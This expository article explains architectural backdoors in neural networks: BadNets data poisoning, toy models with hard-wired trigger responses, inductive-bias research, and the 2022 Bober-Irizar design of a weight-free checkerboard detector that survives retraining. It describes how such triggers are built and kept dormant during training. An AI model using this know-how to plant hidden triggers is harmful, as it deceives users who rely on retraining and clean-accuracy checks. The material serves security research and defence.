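# Architectural backdoors: can a neural network's inductive bias hide a trigger?

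## Architecture, inductive bias and hidden triggers

An architectural backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a neural network's design and that a secret pattern in the input activates. A network's architecture is the fixed plan of its operations and connections, and its weights are the numbers set by training. Most known backdoors are in the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first one built into an architecture, and researchers have since asked how far a network's design can determine, before any training, how it responds to the secret pattern.

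Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers a, multiplies it by a table of weights w, adds a list of offsets b and applies a fixed function φ, so its output is φ(w·a + b). The architecture consists of the number of layers, their width, the choice of φ and the connections between layers, all of which the designer chooses before training. Training sets the values in w and b (the offsets count as weights too). During training, the network makes a prediction for an example whose right answer is known, and a loss function turns the error into one number. Gradient descent then computes each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight whose gradient is zero does not change.

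Training examples never settle what a network should do on every input, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples and disagree elsewhere. Something else must determine which rule the learner chooses, and this is now called its inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called it "bias" in 1980 and defined it, in the wording that Gordon and Desjardins quote, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. Mitchell also proved, as *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts, that a learner without bias cannot do better than memorise.

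Architecture is one of the main sources of inductive bias in neural networks. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes this bias as something implicit that designers build into the architecture. The standard example is the convolutional network, which is designed for images. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains it as a general network with many connections removed and the remaining ones made to share weights, so that it treats a shape the same way wherever it lies in the picture. Wilson calls this kind of limit a restriction bias, in contrast to a soft bias, which rules out no solutions but prefers some to others that fit the data equally well. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), soft biases matter more than restriction biases in large networks. Either kind could be useful to an attacker, because clean training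 data don't determine how a network should respond to a secret pattern.

### BadNets: a backdoor planted through the data

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears when a secret pattern, the trigger, is present. The model otherwise works normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) began research on these backdoors. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, lists its attack as the first of its type and notes that Chen and colleagues introduced a similar one at about the same time.

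Gu and colleagues considered a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and outsources the training to a firm. The user specifies the architecture and supplies the data, the firm returns the weights, and the user accepts them if the network is accurate enough on examples the firm has not seen. A dishonest firm needs weights that pass this check but make the network misbehave on the trigger. In this scenario the firm may not change the architecture, so it has to find weights that make the user's own architecture both handle ordinary inputs accurately and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues therefore drew but set aside the more obvious design, in which a second network detects the trigger and a final layer then overrides the first network's output.

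They found such weights by data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data to change what the model learns. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger, replaced the correct label with the attacker's and trained as usual. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, they used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. A network trained on clean data was right 99.5% of the time. The poisoned networks' error rates on ordinary digits were at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and even in the worst of the 90 cases they gave the attacker's label on all but 0.09% of triggered digits. Poisoning no more than a tenth of the training set was enough. With traffic signs and a trigger the size of a sticky note, the networks classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed limit signs, and one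 of them did so with 95% confidence on a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office.

### Measuring a backdoor, and trying to remove it

Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which the attacker wants to keep high to avoid suspicion. Triggered accuracy is its accuracy on inputs with the trigger, scored against the correct labels, so a low value means an effective backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also divide clean accuracy by triggered accuracy. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network without a backdoor scored 81.4% clean and 77.8% triggered, a ratio of 1.05. The best of 50 networks with a BadNets backdoor scored 81.2% and 10.1%, a ratio of about eight. The network without a backdoor is a necessary baseline because the trigger covers part of the picture, which slightly lowers any network's accuracy.

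Triggered accuracy suits an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. The natural measure for a targeted attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that give the output the attacker wants. Triggered accuracy doesn't determine this rate. If a backdoor assigns every triggered image in a balanced ten-class set to one class, its success rate is 100% but its triggered accuracy is 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to that class. Random guessing would also give a triggered accuracy of 10%, with a far lower success rate.

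A user who receives a suspect network can train it again in two ways. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, usually on the user's own data. Retraining from scratch discards all the weights and trains the same architecture from new random ones. Gu and colleagues tested a procedure between the two. They took a backdoored network for American traffic signs, kept its early layers and retrained only the last three, from fresh weights, on Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network produced the same way from one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The neurons that had responded to the trigger in the American network were in the layers the researchers kept, and they still responded to it after the retraining.

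Retraining from scratch, by contrast, seemed to remove a backdoor completely. A BadNets backdoor consists of particular weight values. Once the user replaces these with random values and trains on data without triggered examples, nothing connects the trigger with the attacker's label. Bober-Irizar and colleagues assumed that retraining removes backdoors in the weights, and their measurements support this. BadNets backdoors faded slowly under fine-tuning, but after the researchers redrew the weights and trained on a face-recognition task, the trigger affected the network no more than it affected one that had never had a backdoor. The argument for retraining assumes, however, that the attacker changed only the weights or the data.

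### A model with two weights

A very small model makes it possible to check that assumption by hand. Let the output be

ŷ = w1·x1 + w2·x2

and let the target be y = 2·x1, so that the second input ought to have no effect. In every training example x2 = 0. The trigger sets x2 = 1. With the loss ½(ŷ − y)², the gradients for a single example are

- for w1: (ŷ − y)·x1
- for w2: (ŷ − y)·x2

On the clean data, the error ŷ − y equals (w1 − 2)·x1, so the gradient with respect to w1 is (w1 − 2)·x1². Training moves w1 to 2 if some examples have a nonzero x1. The gradient with respect to w2 contains the factor x2, which is 0 on the clean data. This gradient is therefore zero at every step, however large the error, and w2 keeps its initial value.

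When the trigger appears alone, as the input (0, 1), the correct output is 0, but the model outputs w2. That output is 0 if w2 started at 0, and 5 if it started at 5. Both models fit the training data perfectly and are correct on every clean input, so measuring clean accuracy cannot tell them apart.

The same thing happens in linear models of any size. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of them, and it ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) likewise concludes that gradient descent leaves the starting values unchanged in the component of the weights that has no effect on the training predictions. But many training procedures add a small penalty on large weights, which changes the second case. The penalty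 adds a gradient for w2 that shrinks it step by step from 5 towards 0. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows more generally that with a small penalty of this type, gradient descent on a linear model ends close to the smallest weights that fit the data, whatever the starting point.

An attacker who cannot choose the starting value can instead poison the data by adding the example (0, 1) with the label 5. Since x1 = 0, the example does not affect w1, which still goes to 2. The gradient for w2 is now w2 − 5, so w2 moves to 5 from any starting point. The response to the trigger is 5 and the clean predictions are as good as before, as in a small version of BadNets. The response disappears if the user discards both weights, sets w2 back to 0 and trains on clean data, but it returns if the training set still contains the poisoned example. Fine-tuning on clean data without a penalty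 leaves w2 at 5 however long it runs, which makes the toy backdoor more persistent than a real one. The likely reason is that a real network uses the same weights for many inputs, so training on clean examples also disturbs the backdoor.

Finally, give the attacker the architecture and nothing else. The plan of the model now includes a fixed connection that training cannot adjust:

ŷ = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + 5·x2

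On clean data the extra term is zero, so the gradients are unchanged, w1 goes to 2, and w2 stays at 0 if it started there. The response to the trigger is 5. It is still 5 if the user fine-tunes on clean data, or discards the weights, resets w2 to 0 and trains on a different clean data set. A penalty on large weights makes no difference, because it acts on w2 and not on the constant. Real networks start from small random weights rather than zeros. If w2 started at 0.03, the response would be 5.03.

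Training can still cancel this backdoor if the data contain the trigger together with the right answer. If the training set includes the example (0, 1) with its correct label, 0, the model's output there is w2 + 5. The gradient for w2 is also w2 + 5, so training lowers w2 until it reaches −5. The free weight then cancels the fixed connection exactly, and the model no longer responds to the trigger. Bober-Irizar and colleagues ran into this problem in a full-size network. When the part that detects the trigger responded by mistake to ordinary training images, the free weights could learn a copy of the backdoor's signal and subtract it. An architectural backdoor therefore has to stay inactive throughout ordinary training, both to remain hidden and to keep the free weights from learning to cancel it.

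### Hard-wired responses and learned tendencies

A hard-wired response holds for every setting of the weights. With a learned tendency, the architecture only makes the response more probable, and training still has to reach weights that produce it.

On the input (0, 1), the fixed, hard-wired connection adds 5 to the output whatever the values of w1 and w2. The total output is 5 + w2, so setting w2 to −5 hides the response. If the attacker removes w2, leaving ŷ = w1·x1 + 5·x2, the output for (0, 1) is 5 whatever the value of w1, and no training data can change it. In Wilson's vocabulary, this model has a restriction bias, since it cannot express the correct rule. The version with w2 can express every rule that the original model could, and its fixed connection only changes where training starts. The claim that a backdoor survives any training therefore holds only if the free weights cannot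 cancel its signal.

For a learned tendency, take away the constant and make the two inputs share a weight, much as the connections in a convolutional network do:

ŷ = w·(x1 + x2)

At w = 0 the trigger has no effect. Training on the same clean data moves w to 2, after which the trigger adds 2 to the output. Ordinary training created this response because the architecture also applies the weight learned for x1 to x2. Nobody tampered with the data or the starting weights, and the architecture contains no ready-made response. This tendency can be strong enough to persist when the training data contradicts it. If we add one correctly labelled triggered example, (0, 1) with label 0, to one clean example, (1, 0) with label 2, the best fit is w = 1, which is wrong on both. However, the attacker no longer controls what the response is, because it depends on the training data. If the target had been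 −3·x1, the trigger would have added −3.

These two models correspond to two claims about architectural backdoors. It is well established that an architecture can contain a fixed response to a trigger. There is only thin evidence for the much more ambitious claim that someone can design an architecture so that ordinary training produces a response of the attacker's choosing. A single trained network that reacts to a trigger supports neither claim, since the model whose w2 started at 5 reacts in the same way. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to redraw the weights many times and test the network before and after training. A hard-wired response is present from the first random draw, whereas a learned tendency appears only after training, and then in most of the runs.

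## What an architecture makes a network learn

Some properties of a network hold for every setting of its weights, and no training can remove them. The best-known example comes from image classifiers. A convolutional layer computes the same weighted sum at every position p of a picture x,

h(p) = φ(Σ w(k)·x(p + k) + b)

where k runs over the pixels of a small window. If an object moves ten pixels to the right, the values of h that it produced also move ten pixels to the right. Global pooling then replaces all the values h(p) with their average, which does not depend on where in the picture they arose. The output is therefore the same for both pictures, whatever numbers w and b contain, and no training set could teach this network to report whether the object is on the left or the right. Real networks keep the guarantee only approximately, because windows at the edge run over the border of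 the picture and because many layers skip positions to save computation.

This guarantee makes the network ignore something, whereas a hard-wired backdoor makes it react to a trigger. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), the architecture determines which functions are available, and the optimiser (the rule for changing the weights during training) selects one of them. But the architecture also affects which one is selected.

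### Slowly varying functions come first

Any reasonable function can be written as a sum of waves, and the higher a wave's frequency, the faster it changes as the input changes. For an image classifier, the input is the whole picture, so frequency means how quickly the output changes from one picture to a similar one, not how fine the detail within a picture is.

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function first, a tendency it called spectral bias. It mainly studied networks whose fixed function φ is the ReLU, max(0, z), because these compute functions made of straight pieces, which are easier to analyse. In trained networks, random disturbances of the weights affected the low-frequency parts less than the high-frequency parts. The bias also depends on the data, and high frequencies were easier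 to learn when the data lay on a surface with a complicated shape within the input space. This is because a function that varies slowly across the input space can still change quickly along a path that winds back and forth through it.

Most of the early evidence came from theory and simplified experiments. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured the bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A good classifier can therefore be smooth around ordinary pictures but vary quickly away from them, where inputs containing a trigger would lie.

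The neural tangent kernel explains why a wide network learns some functions before others. Suppose that training takes a small step to correct an error on the example x′. The step changes the weights, so it also changes the output at other inputs x. The size of this side effect is proportional to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. K is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and it is 0 when a correction at x′ leaves the output at x alone. (In the model with two weights, K is 0 between the trigger and every clean example.)

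For n training examples, the values of K form an n-by-n table. If e is the list of current errors and η is the step size, one step of gradient descent on the squared loss gives approximately

e(new) = e − η·K·e

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Each step therefore multiplies the part of the error that follows this pattern by 1 − ηλ. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% of that part remains if ηλ is 0.1, but about 90% remains if ηλ is 0.001. The network therefore first learns the functions that correspond to the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

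In very wide networks, K barely changes during training and is nearly the same for any random initialization of the weights. For a given set of inputs, it therefore depends almost entirely on the architecture, which is why researchers could later use it to search for vulnerable architectures. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that the network learns each of these patterns separately, at a rate set by the pattern's eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, they showed that slowly varying patterns are easier to learn. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extended the analysis to inputs outside the training set and to deep networks with convolutional and residual layers. These results describe wide networks whose kernel stays nearly constant. In networks of ordinary width, K can change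 substantially during training, which makes the order of learning harder to predict.

### Most random weights give simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2018) studies how a network's weights determine the function it computes, before any training. Many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, suppose a single unit outputs max(0, w·x + b) for inputs x between 0 and 1, with w and b drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The output is 0 for every x in three eighths of the draws, a straight line in another three eighths, and a line with a bend in only a quarter.

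Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that large networks behave similarly. Their argument comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a simple map favours some outputs over others, the theory implies that short programs can produce the favoured ones. It does not prove that a given map favours any outputs, so the claim about networks also needs experimental evidence.

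*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) reports such experiments on many architectures and concludes that the preference for simple functions depends on the network's components. The researchers gave small networks random weights and computed their outputs on a grid of input points. They measured the complexity of each resulting function by the average frequency of its waves, the average order of the polynomials that make it up, and how well a standard algorithm could compress it. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, at any depth and with weights of any size. With a sine, a Gaussian or a tanh (an S-shaped curve) in place of the ReLU, complexity rose steeply with depth and with the size of the weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for all of these functions. Multiplying internal values by one another,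 as language models do in their attention layers, raised complexity. Network width made no difference.

Another architecture, built to have no preference among frequencies, produced functions that looked like white noise when its weights were random. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new examples.

### One constant can change what a network learns

The same components affected what networks learned in training. In one task, Teney and colleagues gave networks a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, with a label that depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by M. They used M = 10, 7 and 4; a smaller M makes the label switch more often. ReLU networks could fit the training examples perfectly in all three versions, but they labelled new examples correctly only when M = 10. The researchers then multiplied the input to each activation function φ by a fixed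 constant α, so that each layer computed φ(α(w·a + b)). With the right α, some networks with activation functions other than ReLU learned all three versions, and the versions with a smaller M needed a larger α. Other networks failed at every α the researchers tried, so a suitable level of complexity helps but is not enough.

A second experiment comes closer to what an attacker would need. The inputs were handwritten digits beside a band of colour. In the training data, both the digit and the strength of the colour predicted the label. With a small α, the trained networks relied on the colour. They learned the digit better with an intermediate α, but worse again with a still larger one. All the networks were trained on the same data, and α is part of the architecture, so a designer could use it to influence which feature a network learns in ordinary training. However, the colour was in the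 training data and predicted the label, whereas a trigger is absent from clean data.

Architecture can influence what a network learns beyond determining the function from which training starts. When Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased towards simple ones, training did not end at a complex function.

They also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They drew 1,000 sets of random weights and generated a sequence of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each. The sequences were fairly simple, and replacing the function φ raised or lowered their complexity, much as in the small networks. In later work, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) presents a method that discovers new functions φ from scratch. The paper attributes shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an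 easy feature such as the coloured band, to the preference for simplicity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports that different choices of φ significantly improved transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on a sequence-copying task.

### Architecture or optimiser

For an attacker who controls only the architecture, it matters how much of the inductive bias comes from the architecture and how much from gradient descent, because the user chooses the optimiser and could change it. Researchers have tried to separate the two with a method called guess and check, in which they draw random weights repeatedly until a network fits the training data, then test it on new examples. This method doesn't use gradient descent, so any success on new examples must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

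*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes two studies of this kind that disagree. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check did as well as gradient descent and improved as the networks became wider. Peleg and Hein found that it did worse and that extra width helped only gradient descent. Theory gives some support to both sides. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weight settings produce functions that a much narrower network could compute, but adds that the consequences for practical optimisers remain open. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives guarantees about performance on new examples from the architecture of deep ReLU networks, assuming that the learner picks at random among the weights that fit the data. It also mentions a 2025 result in which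 gradient methods did better than random sampling on matrix factorisation, a simple model of a deep network.

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the choice of optimiser also shapes what a network learns. Optimisers differ in how they measure the size of a step in the weights, which leads them to different solutions even on the same architecture and data. Teney and colleagues accept that gradient descent has its own biases and note that it can reach complex functions that random sampling would almost never find. An attacker could therefore rely on the architecture for part of the bias, but a tendency tested with one optimiser might weaken or disappear with another.

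### Preferred directions

A grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers. A direction in this space is a pattern that one can add to the picture, so a trigger that consists of a fixed faint pattern is also a direction. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, asked whether an architecture makes some directions easier to learn than others. They built many artificial data sets, each with a single useful direction v. Every example had the form

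x = ε·y·v + noise

where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise is perpendicular to v. The component of x along v therefore gives the label without error. In the main experiment ε was 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 3 in each of the other directions, and each network trained on 10,000 examples. The directions v were waves of different frequencies across the picture.

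The data sets differed only in the direction v, but this sharply changed how well some networks classified new examples. DenseNet-121, a large image classifier, reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training examples for every direction but did well on new examples for only a few. ResNet-18 and VGG-11, two other standard classifiers, also fitted the training data almost perfectly but failed on new examples for some directions. Logistic regression, a linear model with a single layer, classified all new examples correctly for every direction.

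The main cause of the differences in accuracy across frequencies was pooling, which here means averaging over small neighbourhoods and keeping only some positions. Waves of different frequencies can look identical after pooling, so noise from one frequency covers the signal from another. Pooling can also slow training in some directions even when no information is lost. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, accuracy became similar across frequencies, although this also increased the networks' capacity.

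The preferences can be calculated without training data. One can draw random weights many times, compute the gradient g of the output with respect to the input each time, and average g·gᵀ. The eigenvectors of this average, ordered from the direction in which the gradients are largest on average to the one in which they are smallest, are the architecture's neural anisotropy directions. Each architecture the researchers tested had its own ordered list, and accuracy on the artificial data fell steadily from the first directions to the last. For logistic regression, and for a ReLU network with one fully connected hidden layer, the calculation gives the same value in every direction, so these models have no preference.

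To test whether the list matters for real pictures, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues borrowed a method from data poisoning. They changed every CIFAR-10 training image slightly along a few chosen directions, so that the change alone revealed the label, then trained a ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on unchanged ones. When the change lay along the first directions in the list, test accuracy was very low, because the network had learned the planted signal and ignored most of what was in the pictures. When an equally strong and informative signal lay along the last directions, the network learned to classify ordinary images almost as if the signal were not there. An attacker who poisons data would therefore do better to choose a trigger along the early directions, and the researchers warned that their method could strengthen backdoor attacks.

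More data can overcome the preference. On the artificial task, ResNet-18 learned every direction when it had enough training examples. The results come mostly from data that a classifier can separate without error, and the researchers left open what happens when some labels are wrong.

### Behaviour without trained weights

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, asked how much of a task an architecture can perform without trained weights. They searched for architectures with an evolutionary algorithm that started from very small networks and changed them by adding a unit, adding a connection or replacing a unit's function φ. To score a network, they gave all its connections the same weight, ran it with six values of that weight between −2 and 2, and averaged the results. The algorithm kept networks that scored well and had few connections, then repeated the process.

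Gaier and Ha compared the best network for each of three tasks with an ordinary architecture from earlier work. The tasks were swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, making a two-legged figure walk and driving a simulated racing car. Each score is an average over 100 trials, and higher is better.

| Task and architecture | Every weight random | One random weight shared by all connections | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
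|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, searched | 57 ± 121 | 515 ± 58 | 723 ± 16 | 932 ± 6 |
| Pole, ordinary | 21 ± 43 | 7 ± 2 | 8 ± 1 | 918 ± 7 |
| Walker, searched | −46 ± 54 | 51 ± 108 | 261 ± 58 | 332 ± 1 |
| Walker, ordinary | −129 ± 28 | −107 ± 12 | −35 ± 23 | 347 ± 1 |
| Car, searched | −69 ± 31 | 375 ± 177 | 608 ± 161 | 893 ± 74 |
| Car, ordinary | −82 ± 13 | −85 ± 27 | −37 ± 36 | 906 ± 21 |

The searched networks did far better than the ordinary ones when all connections shared one random weight. In the pole controller, for example, the connections push the cart back whenever it moves away from the centre, and a unit with a Gaussian φ pushes hardest when the pole is still. Together these forces set the pole swinging, and the structure produces this behaviour across a wide range of shared weights.

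On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, a network found by architecture search classified 82.0% ± 18.7% of images correctly when all its connections shared one random weight. Its accuracy was 91.9% with the best shared weight and 94.2% after training. A linear classifier with thousands of trained weights scored 91.6%.

These scores are good evidence that structure alone can predispose a network to a particular behaviour. But a user who retrains a network from scratch gives every connection its own random weight, so a backdoor that has to survive retraining should be judged by the first column of the table, where the searched networks failed. Gaier and Ha explain that the exact size of the weights matters little but that the weights must be consistent, especially in sign. They had first tried to search with a separate random weight for each connection. This seemed to work at one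 point, but they found that a bug had given all the connections the same value. Training also removed most of the difference between the architectures, as the last column shows.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a method for networks in which every weight has its own random value. The method finds a good smaller network inside a standard one by choosing which connections to keep, without changing any weight. Because this choice depends on the particular random values, new values require a new choice. An attacker who built a response to a trigger this way would lose it as soon as the user redrew the weights.

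### Room for a second rule

A network that can express the correct rule may also be able to express rules that match it on ordinary data but differ on other inputs. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines this extra capacity precisely for tasks with two labels, +1 and −1. Let h* be the correct rule and H the set of all rules the learner can express, which for a network means all the functions it computes as its weights vary. The memorisation capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs such that, for every choice of one label per set, some rule in H assigns those labels and still agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability 1.

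The linear case shows where this capacity comes from. Suppose that inputs have d numbers but ordinary data fill only an s-dimensional part of the space, and that the correct label is the sign of w*·x. Let u be a direction perpendicular to all ordinary data. Then

(w* + c·u)·x = w*·x

for every ordinary input x and every number c, so the new weights are exactly as accurate as the old ones. If the trigger adds u to the input, and u has length 1, the result changes to w*·x + c. A large positive c makes every triggered input positive, and a large negative c makes it negative. There are d − s independent directions of this kind, and Manoj and Blum show that the memorisation capacity is at least d − s. If pictures with 1,024 pixels filled only 300 dimensions, it would be at least 724. They also prove that when d is large enough compared with s, a random pattern will probably serve as a trigger,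 so the attacker does not even need to know where the ordinary data lie.

Capacity determines whether data poisoning can work in their setting. If the capacity is at least 1 for the sets of inputs that the available triggers can produce, an attacker can plant a backdoor with enough poisoned examples, and a capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. If the capacity is zero, no poisoning attack can succeed under their definition of success, which requires some rule in H to fit both the clean and the poisoned examples without error. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates both results.

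A linear classifier has zero capacity when its boundary must pass through the origin and the data are spread throughout a convex region around the origin. Any tilt away from the correct boundary mislabels a wedge of ordinary inputs, so only the correct rule fits. Data that fill the whole input space do not always rule out other fits. If the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner can use at least two more sign changes than the correct rule needs, it can use two of them to mislabel a single point. Clean accuracy remains perfect because a single point has probability zero.

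The zero-capacity theorem protects against an attacker who can change only the data, because it assumes that H is fixed and contains the correct rule. An attacker who designs the architecture chooses H, and can add capacity or leave out the correct rule, as in the model whose output always included 5·x2.

Spare capacity also doesn't create a backdoor by itself. Clean data don't determine c, just as they didn't determine w2 in the model with two weights, so c depends on the learner's bias. Manoj and Blum give a case in which this bias helps the defender. If the trigger is small, a learner that must classify every example by a clear margin with small weights cannot fit a heavily poisoned training set without error. The defender can treat the remaining error as a sign of poisoning.

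### From broad preferences to one secret pattern

An attacker who wants clean training to produce a backdoor needs the network to be sensitive to one pattern that only the attacker knows. The spectral and simplicity biases are too broad for this because they favour whole classes of functions. Measures of complexity average over many inputs, so a function that misbehaves only on a rare pattern can have almost the same measured complexity as one that never misbehaves.

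Neural anisotropy directions are more specific, but an ordinary architecture does not favour a pattern just because an attacker has secretly chosen it. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used random patterns instead of waves, the networks performed about equally well on most of them. The attacker would have to design an architecture that favours the chosen pattern. The user could then find that pattern by calculating these directions, which requires only the architecture and some random weights.

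Even a strong preference would not determine what the network does when the trigger appears. The average squared gradient, used to calculate these directions, measures the strength of the response but not its sign. If the last layer's weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the same pattern is as likely to raise a given output as to lower it. Clean training can determine the sign, but the result depends on the user's data. An attacker can avoid these difficulties by building both the trigger detector and the response to the trigger into the architecture, so that neither depends on what the network learns.

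## 2022: the first backdoor written into an architecture

In a preprint released in June 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues described an image classifier whose architecture they had modified by hand to detect a trigger and respond to it. A revised version appeared in 2023 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Even if an honest user trains the network from scratch on clean data, its accuracy falls to the level of guessing when a small checkerboard appears in the corner of the picture.

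The preprint names only two similar earlier works. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) described an extra component that checks the input for a digital signature and activates a backdoor if it finds one. Li and colleagues (2021) inserted a malicious payload into networks already compiled for use. The CVPR version groups both with attacks on already trained models. Bober-Irizar and colleagues claimed a new kind of backdoor that remains after the user discards every weight the attacker supplied.

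### What the attacker may change

The user downloads a complete model, with an architecture and weights, or pays a firm to train one. The attacker can change only the model definition, which lists the layers and how they connect, and can use only common components. This gives the attacker less power than running code on the user's machine would. Once the user has the model, the attacker can't set or freeze weights, or choose which ones training may adjust. An attacker who could choose them could supply an ordinary trained detector and prevent training from changing it.

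Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested three situations. In the first, direct use, the user checks the model's accuracy on their own data and then runs it as delivered. In the second, the user fine-tunes the model on a new data set, which popular libraries such as Keras do by default. In the third, the user retrains the model from scratch on a new task.

The preprint gives the attacker full control over training, whereas the CVPR version describes only an attacker who wants to influence it. The difference doesn't matter if the user retrains the model from scratch, because that discards any weights the attacker trained. Retraining from scratch is the hardest case for an attacker, but it is also ordinary, since people often copy model definitions from open-source projects. According to the preprint, several definitions of standard networks such as ResNet already circulate, with small differences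 that affect their performance. A user who noticed an unfamiliar detail in one of them would have little reason to suspect an attack.

### A detector without weights

Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain their design on AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they adapted to pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Its convolutional layers turn the picture into a set of feature maps, a pooling layer reduces each map to a grid of six by six numbers, and fully connected layers compute the class from these grids. The attack replaces the pooling layer. A new connection carries the original picture straight to the replacement, where a detector made only of fixed functions computes how strongly the trigger is present. If a(x) is the normal output of the pooling layer for a picture x, and d(x) is the output of the detector, the new layer passes on

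a(x) + d(x)

Ideally, d(x) is zero for every picture without the trigger, so the network is equivalent to the original and trains as it would have without the attack. When the trigger is present, d(x) is large and corrupts the information that the later layers receive.

The detector has to read the original picture because the attacker can't predict what the inner layers will contain. A filter might respond to vertical edges after one training run and to patches of green after the next. Detectors that read an inner layer failed consistently in the researchers' tests, because retraining a network rearranged its filters even when the data stayed the same.

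A large d(x) does more than add noise. Suppose that the layers after the pooling layer were a single table of weights W, and that the detector added s·v, where v is a fixed pattern and s its strength. The scores for the classes would be

W·(a + s·v) = W·a + s·(W·v)

Only the first term depends on the picture. If s is large enough, the network assigns every picture that contains the trigger to the class with the largest entry in W·v. That class's lead over the others grows with s, so the network is also highly confident. The attacker chooses s and v, but training sets W, so the attacker can't know in advance which class it will be. AlexNet has several layers at this point instead of one, but a signal far larger than everything else should affect them in much the same way.

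### Accidental firing

The first version of the detector looked for a three-by-three block of white pixels, which the researchers placed in the bottom left corner. It steeply amplified white pixels and then replaced each value with the smallest one in the surrounding block, which removed isolated white pixels. Because it did this across the whole picture, and photographs often contain white patches, it also fired on some clean pictures.

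This lowered clean accuracy and allowed training on these correctly labelled pictures to cancel the backdoor. The model with two weights shows how fast this can happen. Let d be the output of a detector, and let the model be

ŷ = w1·x1 + w2·d + 5·d

with the same target as before, 2·x1. Suppose that w1 has already reached 2, and that d is 1 on a share q of the clean examples and 0 on the rest. The average gradient for w2 is then q·(w2 + 5). Each training step of size η multiplies the remaining response, w2 + 5, by 1 − ηq. If η is 0.1 and the detector fires on 1% of the clean examples, 37% of the response is left after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000.

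The backdoor's response also fades during training if the detector d has the same small nonzero value on every clean example, because the average gradient is then d²·(w2 + 5). With d = 0.1, the response fades exactly as fast as when the detector fires fully on 1% of the examples. With d = 0.01, about 95% of it is left after 5,000 steps. In this model, the backdoor lasts longer the closer the detector stays to zero on ordinary inputs. The response is harder to cancel in a full-size network, which has no ready-made weight like w2 attached to the detector.

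Their second version responds to black and white pixels close together. It computes a whiteness score and a blackness score, averages each over the same small block and multiplies the two averages. In a white patch, the blackness score is close to zero, so the product is too. The researchers could no longer take the smallest value in the block, because no pixel can be both black and white.

A simplified calculation shows what this detector can and can't distinguish. Count the share of pure white pixels in a block of nine, multiply it by the share of pure black ones, and ignore all greys:

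| Block of nine pixels | Product |
|---|---|
| All white | 0 |
| Eight white, one black | 8/81 |
| A straight edge, three white and six black | 18/81 |
| Checkerboard, five of one colour and four of the other | 20/81 |

An average doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so a sharp edge between pure black and pure white scores nearly as high as the checkerboard. The detector tests for extreme contrast within a tiny area, and it can serve as a checkerboard detector as long as such contrast is rare in the training pictures. When the researchers trained both versions on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the second was more accurate on clean pictures, and the checkerboard reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. They used this version in all the later experiments.

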